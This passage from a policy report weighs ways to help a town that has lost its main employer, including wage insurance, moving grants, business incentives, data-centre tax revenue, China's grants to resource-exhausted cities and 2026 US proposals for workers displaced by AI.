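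The payment is larger for a worse-paid job, which makes low offers more attractive. In theory, workers should search harder and accept less, which would get them back to work sooner but might leave them in poor jobs. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested this by comparing people just above and just below the age limit of 50. A layoff affects workers aged 49 and 51 in much the same way, so a sudden difference at 50 should come from the eligibility rules.

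The rules for disability insurance also change at 50, which could affect how many people work. To remove that effect, the three economists made the same comparison among workers whose petitions for trade assistance had failed, and subtracted the result. These workers faced the same disability rules but had no wage insurance. The data cover 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. This advantage had disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers slightly too young for the scheme, who had earned an average of $68,630. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months sooner. The new jobs did not clearly pay less, perhaps because wage offers get worse the longer someone is out of work. Eligible workers were no more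 likely to change industry or move to another county. The effects were similar in areas of high and low unemployment, which is encouraging for towns that have just lost a main employer.

Hyman and colleagues put the cost per eligible worker at about $2,970 in payments and $149 in administration. Governments got back an estimated $10,818 per worker through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Slightly over half of that came from the lower spending on benefits. Trade assistance could extend those benefits far beyond the usual 26 weeks, so a scheme without such extensions would save less, but the extra tax alone would still exceed the cost. Most of that tax would go to the federal and state governments, though the town would gain from residents' higher spending.

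Suppose 1,000 of the example town's 3,000 displaced workers are 50 or over. If the scheme worked as well for them, 80 to 170 more people would have jobs during the first two years, for about $3.1 million before any savings. The retraining scheme in the earlier calculation would put 63 more people in work and cost $6.3 million at Project Quest's prices.

The town might not do as well, however. Fewer than 0.3% of Americans starting an unemployment claim were eligible for wage insurance, so they had little effect on other job seekers. In the town, 4,600 people would compete for 1,200 vacancies, and some subsidised workers would get jobs that others would have had. American employers also didn't know which applicants were eligible. In a small town where a third of the laid-off workers qualified, employers could guess, and might offer lower wages.

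The main local task is to tell people that the scheme exists. In a survey that Hyman and colleagues cite, only 53% of eligible workers knew about it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program* (2022) counts 2,410 recipients in the 2021 fiscal year, 11.3% of everyone in the wider programme.

Strict rules can also keep people out. A Canadian trial covered 75% of the gap between a worker's old and new wages but required a full-time job within 26 weeks, and a German scheme required workers to apply before starting the new job. Few people used either, and neither clearly had large benefits. The Canadian deadline would have excluded over 30% of the eligible Americans who found work, because they took longer than 26 weeks to find it.

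The evidence is strongest for people around 50 and limited for younger workers, who may benefit from a new qualification for several decades. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance is better value, since training under the same programme cost an average of $13,724 per trainee in 2021. Neither has accepted new groups of workers since 2022.

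### Paying people to move

Few factory workers leave a town that has lost its main industry, and the cost of moving may be one reason. In the mid-2000s, Germany helped unemployed people who had a job offer that would require a daily round trip of more than 2.5 hours. They could get up to €4,500 for moving costs, or up to €260 a month for six months towards a second home near the job. This help cost an average of €1,177 per person in 2006, compared with €6,420 for vocational training, but fewer than 1% of people who became unemployed received it.

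The first results showed large gains in pay and employment. *The Return to Labor Market Mobility* (Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt, 2015) studied men who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Some employment offices promoted moving much more than others, and the study used this difference to separate the effect of aid for moving from the ambition of the people who ask for it. Recipients earned a first wage 25% higher than similar men who didn't receive the aid. Two years after starting the new job, they were 24 percentage points more likely to be in work.

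Later work by the same economists cast doubt on that method. *The Intended and Unintended Effects of Promoting Labor Market Mobility* (Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt, 2022) compared job seekers on either side of the boundaries between employment office districts. Where offices promoted mobility aid more heavily, job seekers applied for more distant jobs but sent fewer applications in total. A typical increase in promotion lowered their employment and earnings by about 3.2% to 5.4% over two years.

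The losses fell mainly on people who were unlikely to move. They spent more time on distant vacancies and less on local ones. The 2015 estimate assumed that how strongly an office favoured mobility aid affected only the people who received it, which the later results show was wrong. People who do move may still gain a great deal. But an adviser should probably offer the money to those who already want to leave, and help them search in an unfamiliar labour market, instead of urging everyone to look further away.

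Even fewer people used the American relocation allowance, another part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Activities* records 330 to 706 allowances a year between 1997 and 2002, while 21,000 to 34,000 people a year entered training. In 2021, only 66 of the 21,286 participants received one, though the pandemic may have discouraged moves.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Hyman's estimate that approval for trade assistance made workers in high-unemployment counties about 20 percentage points more likely to move. Either most of the movers never claimed the allowance, or the estimate is too high. A larger grant might not help much. Research that Caliendo and colleagues cite found that changes in the size of moving grants in Sweden had no significant effect on how many people moved.

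Moving aid can also make residents better off while leaving their town poorer. If 300 of the example town's displaced workers leave, the number of job seekers per vacancy falls only from 3.8 to 3.6. If their households average 2.5 people, the town would lose 750 residents, about 0.9% of its population, along with their spending and some tax revenue.

How much a city is harmed when people move away depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who stays but remains unemployed spends little locally and may need more public services. Even so, a mayor has little reason to advertise a grant for leaving town, so a national agency is better placed to run one.

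### Bringing jobs to the town

Governments can offer tax cuts or cash to firms that locate in a particular place, or they can provide services such as advice and staff training to firms there. Incentives are the more expensive option because most of the money rewards decisions that firms would have made anyway. The economist Bartik (2020) puts this share at nine in ten. The true cost of an incentive is therefore much higher than the amount offered:

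$$\text{cost per job created} = \frac{\text{incentive per job}}{\text{share of decisions it changes}}$$

An incentive of $20,000 per job costs $200,000 per job created if it changes one in ten companies' decisions, and $80,000 if it changes one in four. In slides for IPPSR, a policy institute at Michigan State University, Bartik says that at least 75% of the jobs would have come anyway, so one in four is the most favourable case.

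Some new jobs go to newcomers or people who already have jobs, rather than to people who would otherwise be out of work. In later slides for IPPSR, Bartik estimates that 34 of every 100 new jobs in a distressed area raise the local employment rate, compared with 15 in an average area and 4 in a booming one. The table shows the cost per job from those slides divided by these shares.

| Policy | Cost per job | Cost per extra resident in work, distressed area | Cost per extra resident in work, average area |
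|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to businesses | $38,000 | $112,000 | $253,000 |
| Customised training | $40,000 | $118,000 | $267,000 |
| Infrastructure | $75,000 | $221,000 | $500,000 |
| Tax incentives | $212,000 | $624,000 | $1,413,000 |

The illustrative retraining scheme would cost $100,000 per additional person in work, or $210,000 if it raised employment among its 600 participants by 5 percentage points. So in a distressed town, advice and customised training for employers could cost about as much as retraining the unemployed, or less. This help for employers also adds vacancies, whereas retraining mainly changes who can fill them.

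In a customised training programme, a community college trains workers for a particular firm at little or no cost to the firm. *Helping Manufacturing-Intensive Communities*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, reports that factory communities gained more jobs in states that invested more in such programmes. It also finds that each dollar cut from business costs does not bring a large gain in job growth.

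Advice for small and medium manufacturers also seems to create jobs cheaply. An adviser may recommend new machines, so some firms could end up with fewer employees, though they may be less likely to close. State or regional centres can employ the specialists, but someone in the town still has to know which firms could use their help.

Even at $40,000 per job, replacing all 3,000 jobs would cost $120 million, more than the example town's yearly budget. Only a state or national government could pay for a programme of that size.

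The best-studied American example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933 that brought dams, electricity and better transport to a poor farming region. The economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti compared the region with others where Congress considered creating similar agencies but never did. Farm employment grew faster in the Tennessee Valley at first but fell back when the subsidies ended. Manufacturing employment kept growing faster for decades afterwards, apparently because existing factories made the region more attractive to other manufacturers.

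Kline and Moretti estimated that the investment raised national productivity enough to justify its cost. But losses in other regions cancelled out the additional benefits of having more factories close together in the valley. The programme also covered a region far larger than one local labour market and provided things the region lacked, such as cheap electricity. A carpet town that already has power and good roads would probably gain less from similar spending.

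### Aid to places or to people

Some economists would give aid to displaced workers rather than to their cities, and let the workers decide where to live. Aid to a place can raise rents, attract newcomers who take the new jobs, or just move work from one town to another. It may also persuade people to stay where their prospects are poor. Caliendo and colleagues cite several studies to support their view that transfers to disadvantaged areas often have little success.

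But many displaced workers stay whether or not their town gets help, and cash for individuals may not be enough to keep the town's shops and schools open. Place-based policies could also raise national employment, even if they only move jobs from booming areas to distressed ones. By Bartik's figures, a job in a distressed area is more than eight times as likely to raise the local employment rate as one in a booming area.

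The case for aiding places therefore depends on how many of the jobs go to residents without work. Bartik suggests improving their chances with child care, reliable used cars and job training.

The United States has hardly tried place-based aid for towns that lost jobs to trade, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. A programme created alongside the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45 million in total and took more than three years to start paying out. Congress created another in 2009, but it had ended by 2012. Neither programme had enough time or money to show what sustained help could do.

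### Data centres as a new source of tax

A data centre that paid $4.6 million a year in property tax would replace all the revenue the example town lost. If it had 100 permanent employees, it would replace about 3% of the lost jobs. Construction would employ many more people, but only for a few years. These figures are illustrative, and exemptions or discounts could make the tax much lower. The tax revenue would also fall unless the owner kept replacing the servers.

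A small town would need lawyers and tax specialists to negotiate with a large technology company, so even this option requires administrative capacity. Residents also may not want a data centre. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) describes protest signs in towns near Philadelphia and complaints about noise, water use and electricity bills. Cameron reports J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures showing that 40 of 41 local ballot measures involving data centres in the 2026 midterm elections went against development. Such measures are most likely where opponents are already organised, so they don't show that nearly every town would refuse. A town that has just lost its main taxpayer may be more willing to accept a data centre.

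### China's resource-exhausted cities

China gives extra grants to cities whose mines or forests are running out. Between 2008 and 2011, the central government designated 69 cities, counties and urban districts as "resource-exhausted". They can spend the grants on social security, schools, health care, environmental repair and infrastructure. A city on the list doesn't have to write a competitive bid, but its officials still need the skills to spend the money well.

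Fuxin, a coal city in north-eastern China, became a test case in 2001, before the national list existed. Officials promoted farming and food processing, and later wind power. The population of Fuxin and its surrounding counties still fell from 1.82 million in the 2010 census to 1.65 million in the 2020 census. It might have fallen further without help, so the decline alone doesn't show that the policy failed.

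Chinese researchers have often compared cities on the list with other mining cities, before and after the listing. Several report that the listed cities' economies moved away from mining, but the effect on employment is less clear. A city with little coal left will depend less on mining whether or not it gets a grant. The comparison may also be misleading because coal prices fell steeply after 2012. This hurt cities that still had large mines, which could make the listed cities look more successful than they were.

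Governments could give the same kind of grant to towns affected by automation, but they would need a different eligibility test. Geologists can estimate how much coal is left, whereas nobody can measure in advance how many people a factory will need in ten years. A government could pay the grant automatically when a town's total employment falls by a set amount, whatever the cause.

### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

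American politicians, companies and think tanks have proposed so many schemes that Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes the result as "a soup, not a plan". The bills and resolutions below were still proposals in early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Longer unemployment benefits would reach small towns most easily, because states already have offices and records for paying them. Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democratic senators introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act in October 2026. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits under the bill could last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%. If that is the statewide rate, layoffs in one mill town would hardly affect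 it, and the town's workers could run out of benefits while the state was doing well.

Wage insurance would also need little work from local governments. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, proposes federal wage insurance and a national system of unemployment benefits. The AI company Anthropic supports wage insurance and training grants in its policy framework, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) includes cost estimates. None of these proposals is a bill before Congress.

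Public jobs would require much more from a town. Representative Ayanna Pressley's resolution for a federal job guarantee calls for locally run jobs that pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). At that rate, 500 full-time jobs would cost about $26 million a year in wages alone, or $52,000 each. The town would also have to find useful work, supervise it and run the payroll. Even if Congress adopted the resolution, that would not by itself create such a programme.

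*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill to tax tokens, the small units of text that language models process. If AI caused mass unemployment, the money would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Many towns need such work, but someone local would have to plan the projects.

Other proposals focus on who should pay. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, would create a trust fund, paid for by large AI companies, for workers and families, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Supporting Workers in an AI World* (2026). Such a fund would help a small town only if the money were distributed by formula or went directly to workers. If towns had to compete for grants, those with the fewest staff could again miss out.

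*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) suggests that unions should run unemployment benefits and retraining, but a town without a union branch would first need to build one. In 2026, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched Raise Us, a $500 million fund to help workers through the AI transition (Masters of Scale, *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*). At Project Quest's cost of $10,500 per person, $500 million would train about 48,000 people nationwide.

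Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* that earlier government programmes did little for displaced workers and that such programmes could leave millions of people idle. The evidence on wage insurance partly counters this, since only people who take a job receive the money, and those eligible returned to work sooner. But that scheme was small, and nobody knows whether it would work as well for millions.

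Officials would also have to decide who qualifies for any programme limited to people displaced by AI. In the first six years of Trade Adjustment Assistance, officials approved none of the 26 applications. Proving that software caused a job loss could be harder than proving that trade did, especially if the employer also cut staff in a recession or sent the work abroad. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth therefore suggests helping most displaced workers regardless of the cause, and approving people in high-risk occupations automatically. Help regardless of cause would also cover a cook who loses a job because the mill's former workers can no longer afford to eat out.
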